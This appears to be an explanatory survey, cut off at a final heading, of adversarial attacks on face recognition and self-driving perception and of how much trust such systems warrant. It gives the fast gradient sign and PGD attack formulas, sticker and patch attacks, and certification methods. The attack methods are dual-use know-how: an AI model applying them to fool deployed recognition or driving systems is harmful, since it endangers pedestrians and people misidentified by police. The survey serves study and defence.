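# Trust in face recognition and self-driving cars under adversarial attack

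## What trust means here and how these systems work

Face recognition systems compare images of faces to confirm or find out who someone is. Self-driving cars use cameras and other sensors to locate the road, the signs and the people around them, and steer accordingly. Both depend on deep neural networks, which are programs with many layers of arithmetic. Developers train them on examples instead of writing out what a face or a stop sign looks like. These networks do very well on ordinary images. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), an expert review of the field in the United States, reports that the leading 2023 algorithms succeed 99.9 percent of the time when they search 12 million police mugshots for a matching face. Accuracy falls sharply when the subject does not cooperate or the photograph is not a standard portrait.

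An adversarial attack is an attempt to make such a network fail by designing its input. Researchers have made accurate networks misclassify images by changing the images too slightly for people to notice. They have also printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and put black and white stickers on road signs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists both cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. These results bear on whether anyone should trust these systems, but how much depends on what lies between the network's output and the person affected, and on what trust is.

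### From an image to a list of scores

A digital colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, so a face image of 112 by 112 pixels, a common input size in face recognition, is a list of 37,632 numbers. A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that assigns such a list to a category. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes the results through a simple non-linear function.

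*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) describes the convolutional network, the standard design for classifying images. Its convolution layers extract useful features from the image, and pooling layers shrink the result. The last layers combine these features into one raw number zᵢ for each category i, which the network usually converts into a score with the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The scores add up to 1, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer.

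Developers set the network's weights by training it. They feed it labelled images, measure its error with a formula called the loss, and repeatedly adjust every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The network's scores look like probabilities, but answers with a score of 0.99 are not guaranteed to be right 99 times in 100. Machado and colleagues note that classifiers' wrong answers to adversarial images usually come with high confidence, so a high score is poor protection against an attack.

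### Comparing two faces

A face matcher uses the same kind of network but stops one step earlier. As the National Academies explain, a detector first finds the face in the picture, and software crops and resizes it. The network then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers describing the face. A short piece of code compares two templates and produces a similarity score, often between 0 and 1. Training raises the score for two photographs of the same person and lowers it for photographs of different people. No two photographs of a face are identical, so the comparison can't require an exact match the way a password check does.

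Someone has to choose a threshold T, and the system accepts a pair of images as the same person if their similarity score is at least T. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) defines both error rates as functions of T. The false match rate, FMR(T), is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above T. The false non-match rate, FNMR(T), is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below T. Raising T never increases the false match rate and never decreases the false non-match rate. A bank that wants to let fewer strangers into its customers' accounts must therefore reject more of its real customers, unless it buys a better algorithm. The false match rate covers only strangers who are not trying to impersonate anyone, so it can't be used to estimate how often the system would accept a person in a silicone mask.

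The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) distinguishes two uses of face recognition. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks a face against a single claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone or an officer inspects a traveller's document. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a database for anyone who resembles the face, as police do with an image from a security camera.

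A search compares one face with many records, and each comparison is another chance for a false match. If each comparison had an independent false match rate of one in a million, a search of N records would produce at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N. That is about 10 percent for 100,000 records and nearly 100 percent for 12 million. Real comparisons are not independent and algorithms differ, but this effect is why NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) treats the false positive rate of a search as depending on both the number of people enrolled and the threshold T.

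The same test series distinguishes an investigation mode, with T at zero, from an identification mode, with T above zero. In investigation mode, the system always returns its best candidates, however poor, and a person has to judge them. In UK police searches, both the match threshold and the number of candidates returned can be adjusted, according to the National Physical Laboratory, which evaluated one of the algorithms.

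A second figure for a search of 12 million faces shows how much the setting matters. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, report that a leading algorithm missed 5.8 percent of enrolled people, compared with the National Academies' 0.1 percent, when its threshold allowed only one false alarm in a thousand searches for people not in the database. Some of the gap exists because the 5.8 percent figure comes from older algorithms, but that figure also depends on a strict limit on false alarms, and the National Academies do not mention such a limit for theirs.

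### From a car's sensors to its brakes

A self-driving car repeats the following steps many times a second. Cameras record images, and many cars add radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects with positions. Within this software, a detector draws a box around each object in an image and scores its category, and a tracker links the boxes from one moment to the next. Prediction software estimates where other road users will go. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Some makers now train one large network to do most of these tasks, which makes the stages less distinct, though the system still has to do every task.

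Two kinds of error matter at the perception stage. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. Neither error necessarily causes a crash. If the detector misses a stop sign for three frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera, the tracker may bridge the tenth-of-a-second gap. A stored map may also contain the sign, or lidar may register an obstacle that the camera missed. But the planner's only view of the street comes through perception, so an error that persists and that no other source corrects ends up in the plan. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wants, therefore means little without knowing whether the researchers counted images or whole drives.

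The role of the human also differs. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and correct mistakes. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, driverless operation, the car needs no human fallback within stated conditions, such as a particular city, so a passenger only decides whether to ride. With driver assistance, safety depends partly on the driver's trust, since a driver who trusts the car too much stops checking it.

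### Adversarial examples and threat models

If a classifier f labels an image x correctly, an adversarial example is an altered image x' = x + δ with f(x') ≠ f(x), where the perturbation δ satisfies ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. This limit is meant to keep the correct label the same. Without it, an attacker could replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a speed limit sign, and the classifier should then change its output.

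Researchers measure the size of δ in several ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L₂ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the L₀ measure counts the pixels changed. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an L∞ limit of 8 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such limits match real threats poorly. They defend the limits as precise enough to test, and add that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That inference is convincing for an attacker who has more freedom than the norm allows, but less so for one who must work through a camera and so cannot set pixels one by one.

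The definition changes slightly for a face matcher, which outputs a similarity score instead of a category. The attacker tries to move this score across the threshold T. Impersonation means raising the score against another person's template to T or above, and evasion means lowering the score against one's own template below T.

Whether an attack is a serious danger depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. Developers use calculus to work out how to adjust the weights to reduce the loss, and the attacker can use the same method to work out how to adjust pixels to increase it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge but can often submit images and observe the results. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer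 than 1,000 such queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker avoids most of these queries by training a substitute model, designing the adversarial example with full knowledge of that model, and then using the example against the real target.

Keeping a system's design secret protects it less than a manufacturer might hope. Biggio and Roli point out in *Wild Patterns* (2018), a history of the field, that even a so-called zero-knowledge attacker knows what task the system performs, and therefore roughly what data its developers used. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand an ignorant one, but the reverse does not follow.

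What the attacker can change matters at least as much. An attacker who edits an image file controls the exact numbers that enter the network, while one who puts a sticker on a sign controls only a patch of surface. The numbers then also depend on the distance, angle, light and lens. If c stands for those conditions, the network receives an image R(s + δ, c), where s is the scene, δ is now a change to an object in it, and R is everything the camera does. The attacker has to find one δ that works across most values of c without knowing which will occur. However, the change need not be invisible, because drivers pass graffiti and stickers every day.

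Face recognition can be attacked through the camera or by bypassing it. A presentation attack shows the camera a fake, such as a photograph or a mask. An injection attack replaces the camera's signal with a false image or video, so the attacker can control the input as directly as someone editing a file. Injection is a concern for a bank that verifies customers through their own phones, but much less of one for a staffed border gate with its own fixed camera.

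### Trust, trustworthiness and who is exposed

Most research on trust in machines borrows from research on trust between people. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. Risk is essential to this definition, and predictability alone is not enough for trust. If a manager always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they don't risk bringing any.

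Their definition covers parties that the truster sees as having a will of their own, so it fits a car badly. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, drop that condition and define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. A driver may trust a system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Trust in a machine is therefore a user's willingness to depend on it when something is at stake. A machine's trustworthiness is the degree to which it will do what its users depend on it to do.

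Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Lee and See describe cases of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. More trust is therefore not always better, and *The More You Know* (2019), a study of highly automated driving, suggests that designers use calibrated trust as a benchmark.

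Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people trust a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract, and that any discussion of trust should state the contract. This matters a great deal when someone may attack the system, because "matches faces correctly" and "matches faces correctly when someone is trying to fool it" are different contracts, and a system can meet one without meeting the other. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which the paper uses as a source of contracts, likewise list accuracy and resilience to attack as separate items.

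The other refinement is that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test: measure users' trust, secretly make the system better or worse, and measure again. If trust does not change, something else caused it, such as an attractive interface. They treat warranted and calibrated trust as much the same thing, but *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) separates them, which seems right. A passenger who trusts a robotaxi because the cabin is clean may happen to trust it exactly as much as it deserves. That trust is calibrated by luck, and it would persist after the discovery of an attack that should reduce it.

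All these accounts start from a person who chooses to accept a risk, but many people exposed to these systems make no such choice. A driver who switches on assistance chooses, as does a passenger who orders a driverless car, but a pedestrian at the crossing does not. An account holder may have agreed to face login, but the bank picked the algorithm and set the threshold. A person wrongly matched in a police search may never have heard of the system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to such errors as of March 2026. In those cases, people went to jail because the police trusted the system. Calibrated trust protects pedestrians and suspects only if the operator's trust is calibrated, and they need the system itself to be trustworthy.

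### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

People usually judge whether a system is trustworthy by running it on a collection of images and counting the errors. Jacovi and colleagues observe that trust based on such results is trust in the evaluation, and that it is justified only if the test cases resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, had already explained why an adversary breaks this condition. Standard testing assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test data, but an attacker chooses inputs because they are unusual in a way that causes errors.

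Two quantities define the gap precisely. Let y be the true label of x, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Ordinary error = average over x of 1[f(x) ≠ y]

Error under attack = average over x of the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of 1[f(x + δ) ≠ y]

The error under attack can never be smaller than the ordinary error, since the attacker may choose δ = 0, but it can be high even when the ordinary error is low. The inputs that cause mistakes can be so rare that random sampling almost never finds one, yet lie within ε of almost every ordinary image. An attacker could then make a classifier with almost no ordinary error misclassify almost any ordinary image by altering it slightly.

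More random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a failure. Testers therefore have to search for failures as an attacker would, and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still gets right under a stated attack. This figure usually overstates robustness because testers can rarely find the strongest possible attack, and a better attack may succeed where the tested one failed.

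A buyer who compares products only by their ordinary accuracy can end up choosing the less robust one. Biggio and Roli plot the accuracy of two hypothetical classifiers against the strength of an attack. The classifier that is more accurate without an attack becomes the less accurate of the two as the attack gets stronger.

The worst case should not be the only basis for judging a system. If a fraction p of inputs comes from attackers, the overall error is (1 − p) times the ordinary error plus p times the error under attack. A defence that raises the ordinary error therefore lowers the overall error only if attacks are common enough. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) applies this calculation to one defended model, known as ALP, and finds that choosing it over an undefended model makes sense only if attackers of the assumed kind are present at least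 7.1 percent of the time.

Few roads have that many attackers, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone has much financial motive to make self-driving cars misread signs. A thief trying to get into a bank account has an obvious financial motive. The fraction p also counts every error as equally serious, although missing one pedestrian can be worse than wrongly sending a great many travellers back to the queue.

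## Theory: why accurate classifiers can be fooled

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why accurate networks have adversarial examples so close to ordinary images. Some point to the arithmetic of inputs with many thousands of values, others to the geometry of images or the patterns networks learn to use. These explanations matter for trust because they differ on whether better training could remove the weakness. Other theorists take the weakness as given and try to prove that changes below a certain size cannot affect a particular answer.

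### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score. A perturbation η changes this score by Σ wᵢηᵢ. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight. The score then rises by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however large n is.

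A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1, every weight has size m, and the attacker may change each value by 0.01, or about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The aligned perturbation shifts the score by 0.01 × 150,528 × m, or about 1,505m. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × √150,528 × m, or about 4m. The attack therefore shifts the score nearly 400 times as far as random noise that changes each value by the same amount. This is why a classifier can be accurate on grainy photographs and still be easy to attack.

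A deep network is not linear, but close to an image x its loss J is roughly J(x) + Σ gᵢηᵢ, where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises with the value xᵢ. The same reasoning then gives the attacker's best step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here ∇ₓJ is the list of all the gᵢ. If three values have rates of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the step is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), and the loss rises by about 0.008. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation per image, which is about as much work as a single training step.

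For a linear classifier, the step is exactly the worst possible one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. A deep network that read all ten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. Both tests allowed a change of 0.25 per value, which is large. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost pure black and white. Training the deep network on random noise of the same size barely helped, as expected from the arithmetic.

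The linear account explains how small changes accumulate, but not why training leaves the boundary between classes so close to ordinary images. Whether a shift of 1,505m changes the answer depends on how far the score was from that boundary, and this distance can also grow with the number of inputs.

Evidence has also weakened the linear explanation's description of deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the explanation generally accepted at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested it directly. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, so the paper counted the pieces along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, and they were packed more densely than along random directions. The networks were therefore less linear in the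 adversarial directions, where the theory needed them to be linear, than in random ones. The attack method still works because an attacker only needs a direction in which the loss rises overall.

### Limits set by the geometry of images

Goodfellow and colleagues were fairly optimistic about deep networks because a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists attack. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) asked whether such a function exists, and proved that under certain assumptions about the images, there is a limit to how well any classifier can resist attack.

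The proof assumes that a generator g produces each image from a list z of d random numbers, drawn from the standard normal distribution. It also assumes that g is smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. The proof relies on the fact that, for any d, if a region contains half of the probability, at least 97.7 percent of the probability lies inside the region or within a distance of 2 from it. So most points in any class lie within a short distance of another class. A typical z has a length of about √d, so a distance of 2 becomes small compared with that length as d grows.

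If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)² / 2)

For η = 2L this is 83 percent. With suitable scaling, a typical image has size at least √(d − 1). If L is 1, a change of 2L is therefore at most about 20 percent of that size when d is 100, and about 2 percent when d is 10,000. Another theorem covers transfer attacks. If two classifiers rarely disagree, then for most images a single small perturbation changes the answers of both.

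Measurements in the same paper suggest that the weakness is not inevitable, because real classifiers fail under much smaller perturbations than these theorems require. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the theory implies that at least a quarter of images must change label under a perturbation of 10 percent of the image's size. Ordinary networks reached that failure rate at about 0.02 percent, which is 500 times smaller, and a network trained to resist attacks reached it at 0.2 percent, which is 50 times smaller.

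The theorem also counts every change of label, including those where the picture has become a picture of something else. It applies to any classifier, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that if people do resist small changes, then natural images can't come from a smooth generator with very many dimensions. The theorem's assumptions may therefore be false for photographs of faces and roads. The result is best read as an upper limit on what a defence could achieve, and current networks are far below it.

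### Patterns that people do not use

If geometry doesn't force networks to fail so early, the cause may lie in what they learn. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks learn faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f(x) be any number computed from the image, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker alters each image in the most damaging way allowed. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor the shape of an ear over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

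Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such patterns. They took each training image, chose a target class, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class. A photograph of a dog, for example, might still look exactly like a dog but be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

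With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original images. In a harder version, every image in a class received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled cats. A network that relied on ears and tails would then label real dogs as cats and do worse than guessing, yet this one scored 43.7 percent. The perturbations therefore seem to have carried information that also predicts the labels of ordinary photographs.

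This account also explains transfer attacks, because two networks trained on similar data tend to find the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also misled most often by attacks from the original network. Transfer is one reason keeping a model's weights secret protects it so little.

Ilyas and colleagues conceded that adversarial examples could have other causes, and later work has qualified the theory without overturning the experiment. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that some of the fragile patterns are entangled with the features people recognise, which makes them less strange than they look. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use predictive patterns from what it calls adversarial bugs, which are weaknesses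 specific to one set of weights.

A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers, as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out. If feature j has direction vⱼ and strength aⱼ, the network reads

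aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over the other features i

This sum is called interference. It stays small on natural images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur in nature. Two hundred features of strength 0.1, each with an overlap of 0.05 with another feature, would together have the same effect as that feature at strength 1. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from its experiments that superposition is at least one of the causes, a weaker claim than the one in its title.

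These causes can coexist, and they need different fixes. Training on more ordinary photographs won't remove a pattern that really is predictive, so developers have to change what training rewards. Retraining the network might remove a bug in one set of weights, but the new weights may have other bugs.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

If fragile patterns help a network classify ordinary images, ignoring them should make it less accurate on those images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this trade-off exists in a simple setting.

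A classifier can be accurate but easy to fool if it relies on many faint features. Suppose one obvious feature gives the right label 95 percent of the time, and 10,000 faint features each lean toward the right label by 0.03 but vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the faint features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker who can shift each faint feature by 0.06 reverses the lean, and the average is then wrong about 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier that must withstand this attacker has to ignore the faint features and use the obvious one, which limits its accuracy to 95 percent.

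Researchers disagree about whether real images are like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if any two images from different classes differ by at least 2r, a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust. It gives every point the label of the nearest class, so no change smaller than r will alter a correct answer. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the distances measured between classes in several image collections are large enough for the perturbations researchers usually study. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, although robust training on the same data finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust.

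The two sides are partly answering different questions. Proving that a good classifier exists does not show how to find it from a limited number of photographs, and the distances come from images already in the collections, which may be easier to separate than two similar faces or two speed limit signs seen from far away. In practice, the trade-off has persisted. According to the 2022 paper, the methods it surveys for resisting attacks all significantly reduce ordinary accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of research, puts the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74 percent and cites a projection that reaching a plateau near 90 percent would take roughly a billion times as much computation. The trade-off may not be inevitable, but a buyer choosing a system today should expect one that resists attacks better to be less accurate on ordinary images.

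### What a certificate guarantees

Because someone may always find a stronger attack, some researchers look for proofs that cover every attack up to a given size. The best-known method is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest possible guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

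Suppose f gives the winning answer on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. In the case of two classes, g then gives the same answer for every perturbation whose L₂ norm is below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 0.58.

The proof covers the worst possible classifier f. When the attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is small compared with σ. The winning share falls most if f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and in that case it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a perturbation of size 0.5 leaves the original answer with at least 63 percent of the votes. The guaranteed share reaches one half when ‖δ‖ equals R. The guarantee doesn't depend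 on how f works or on the method the attacker uses to find δ.

But R is small compared with the attacks in question. A sticker might change 5 percent of the 150,528 values, or about 7,526, by 0.5 each. The L₂ norm of that change is √(7,526 × 0.5²), or about 43, which is about 75 times R. Even the change of 0.01 per value in the earlier example has a norm of about 3.9, nearly seven times R. The certificate therefore covers neither attack, though either might still fail. Raising the noise level σ can increase R, but it also destroys detail that the classifier needs.

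Certification is also slow. Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of certifying too large a radius. At that rate, certifying 50,000 images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours (*RRISE*, 2026). Classifying an image from 100 copies, without certifying the answer, took 0.15 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second records four or five frames. With so few copies, the smoothed classifier also declined to answer 12 percent of the time, and an attacker can make it decline more often.

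The word "certified" can also mislead. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that a certificate proves only that a classifier's answer stays the same near the input, not that it is correct. A classifier that gave every image the same label would earn a certificate for all of them. An attacked image can earn one too, since the wrong answer may be as stable as the right one. A car could thus receive a certificate for reading an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. Cullen and colleagues worry that operators who hear of a guarantee will drop other precautions, in which case the certificate would increase trust without making the system more trustworthy.

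Researchers avoid part of this problem by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and certified. The table gives this figure for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with ordinary accuracy in brackets. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues improved on Cohen's results in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) by having an image-generating model remove most of the noise before classification. In *LipNeXt* (2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson built a network whose scores provably can't change faster than the image does, so a large enough lead for the winning class certifies the answer without any added noise.

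| Work | L₂ radius 0.5 | L₂ radius 1.0 | L₂ radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 29% (68%) |
| Hu and colleagues | not reported | 22.4% (41.0%) | not reported |

Progress since 2019 has been substantial. However, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet photographs, so their 64 percent figure could easily be off by nine points. Hu and colleagues' certificates are quick to compute and have no sampling error, but their network misclassifies most ordinary images at this radius. Even the largest radius in the table is about a fourteenth of the size of the example sticker.

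### Certificates for stickers and for faces

A limit on total change is a poor fit for sticker attacks, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a lot. Patch certificates instead limit the area the attacker can change and allow any change within it. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies PatchCleanser, an existing method of this kind, to German traffic signs. It assumes the attacker can place one square patch, covering 2.4 percent of the image, anywhere in the image.

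The method blanks out parts of the image with 36 overlapping square masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. It applies the masks singly and in pairs, which makes 666 combinations, and certifies an image if the network gives the right label for all of them.

This is enough because, if an attacker then adds a patch, the mask that covers it removes every pixel the attacker controls, so any pair containing that mask still produces the right label. When single masks produce conflicting labels, the method accepts a minority label only if it stays the same when its mask is paired with every other mask. The right label passes this test, while a wrong one fails because pairing its mask with the one that covers the patch produces the right label instead.

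With an ordinarily trained network, this certified only 4.8 percent of the test images. A mask large enough to hide a patch can also hide the digits on a speed limit sign, and without them signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the network on masked signs, which raised certified accuracy to 60.0 percent. Accuracy on unpatched signs was 93.7 percent with the defence, compared with 99.2 percent for the ordinary network without it. The guarantee applies to a relevant kind of attack, but it doesn't cover two patches or a single patch of 5 percent, and Saxena and colleagues tested the defence only on image files. *CertMask* (2025) needs fewer calculations to cover patches, but leaves the case of unknown patch size to future work.

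Saxena and colleagues also computed their certificates from clean images whose labels they knew. A car encounters signs that may already have stickers on them, and it isn't given the correct labels. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a method that can verify, for an image that may already contain a patch, that the patch has not changed the returned label. It reaches a certified accuracy of 35.1 percent on patched ImageNet images, for a patch size of 16 pixels. An easier goal is to guarantee an alarm instead of a correct label, which *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does for certain images. The alarm would signal a problem with the sign, but the car would still have to decide what to do.

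Face recognition also has certificates, with a similar gap. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes a face matcher proven to withstand perturbations up to a certain size. The paper's attack generates a new face that the matcher accepts as the target person. Since the attacker doesn't start from an existing photograph, there is no original from which to measure a perturbation, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

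## Laboratory tests with altered image files

Certificates cover few realistic attacks, so researchers learn most of what they know about a classifier's resistance by attacking it. In the usual laboratory test, they alter the pixel values in image files, feed the files directly to the model and count the wrong answers. These tests are inexpensive, and anyone with the same files and model can repeat them, but they assume an attacker who controls every pixel.

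### Defences that failed

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that an optimisation program could make accurate classifiers fail by changing images too slightly for people to notice. Many of the altered images also misled networks that the program had never used. Researchers soon proposed defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, describe three common approaches: training the classifier on adversarial examples, adding a second model that rejects suspicious images, and cleaning each image before classifying it. They count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

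Many of these defences failed because they hid the gradient, which attackers use to work out how to change each pixel, without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. The attack fails, and the developers report high robust accuracy. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if that step were absent, then test whether the resulting image fools the model with the rounding included.

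Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem obfuscated gradients in 2018 and used such substitutions to break several defences from a single conference. Researchers then began to expect defences to be tested with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though the developers had tried their own adaptive attacks.

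Researchers now break defences so routinely that they don't usually regard a single break as a contribution, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues. In the conference version of the same study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that AI agents broke 87 percent of defences rewritten as simple exercises and 37 percent of defences in their original research code. AI models have improved much since then, so today's agents would probably break more.

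Outsiders can't easily check most defences by hand. One team selected 211 papers with public code but could run the code from only 46. Most of the failures were due to outdated libraries and missing documentation. A developer's own figure for robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence until someone motivated to break the defence has tried.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. Madry and colleagues described it in 2017 as a contest between an attacker, who chooses the perturbation δ, and a developer, who chooses the network's weights θ:

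minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here J is the loss, x an image and y its correct label. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the original images, while adversarial training minimises it on the altered version of each image that gives the highest loss.

For each batch of images, the training program first solves the attacker's problem. It starts from a small random perturbation and repeats the step

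δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓJ))

where α is the step size and "clip" moves any value outside the range from −ε to ε back to the nearest limit. This method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it climbs the loss instead of descending it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing robustness, uses a limit of 8 and steps of 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. With those settings, a pixel value of 100 can reach 108 after four steps in the same direction, and it stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

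The program then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. If it has found the true maximum, a theorem by John Danskin implies that a small enough adjustment of this kind also reduces the worst-case loss. The new weights have new weaknesses, so the program must attack again for the next batch.

Adversarial training with ten attack steps per batch needs about eleven gradient calculations per update instead of one. The program finds a strong attack but not necessarily the strongest, so the network's resistance is not guaranteed. The network learns to resist the kind and size of change that the developer chose, so training against a shift of 8 in every pixel value does not ensure that it will resist a sticker that changes a few values by 128.

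### The best robust accuracy so far

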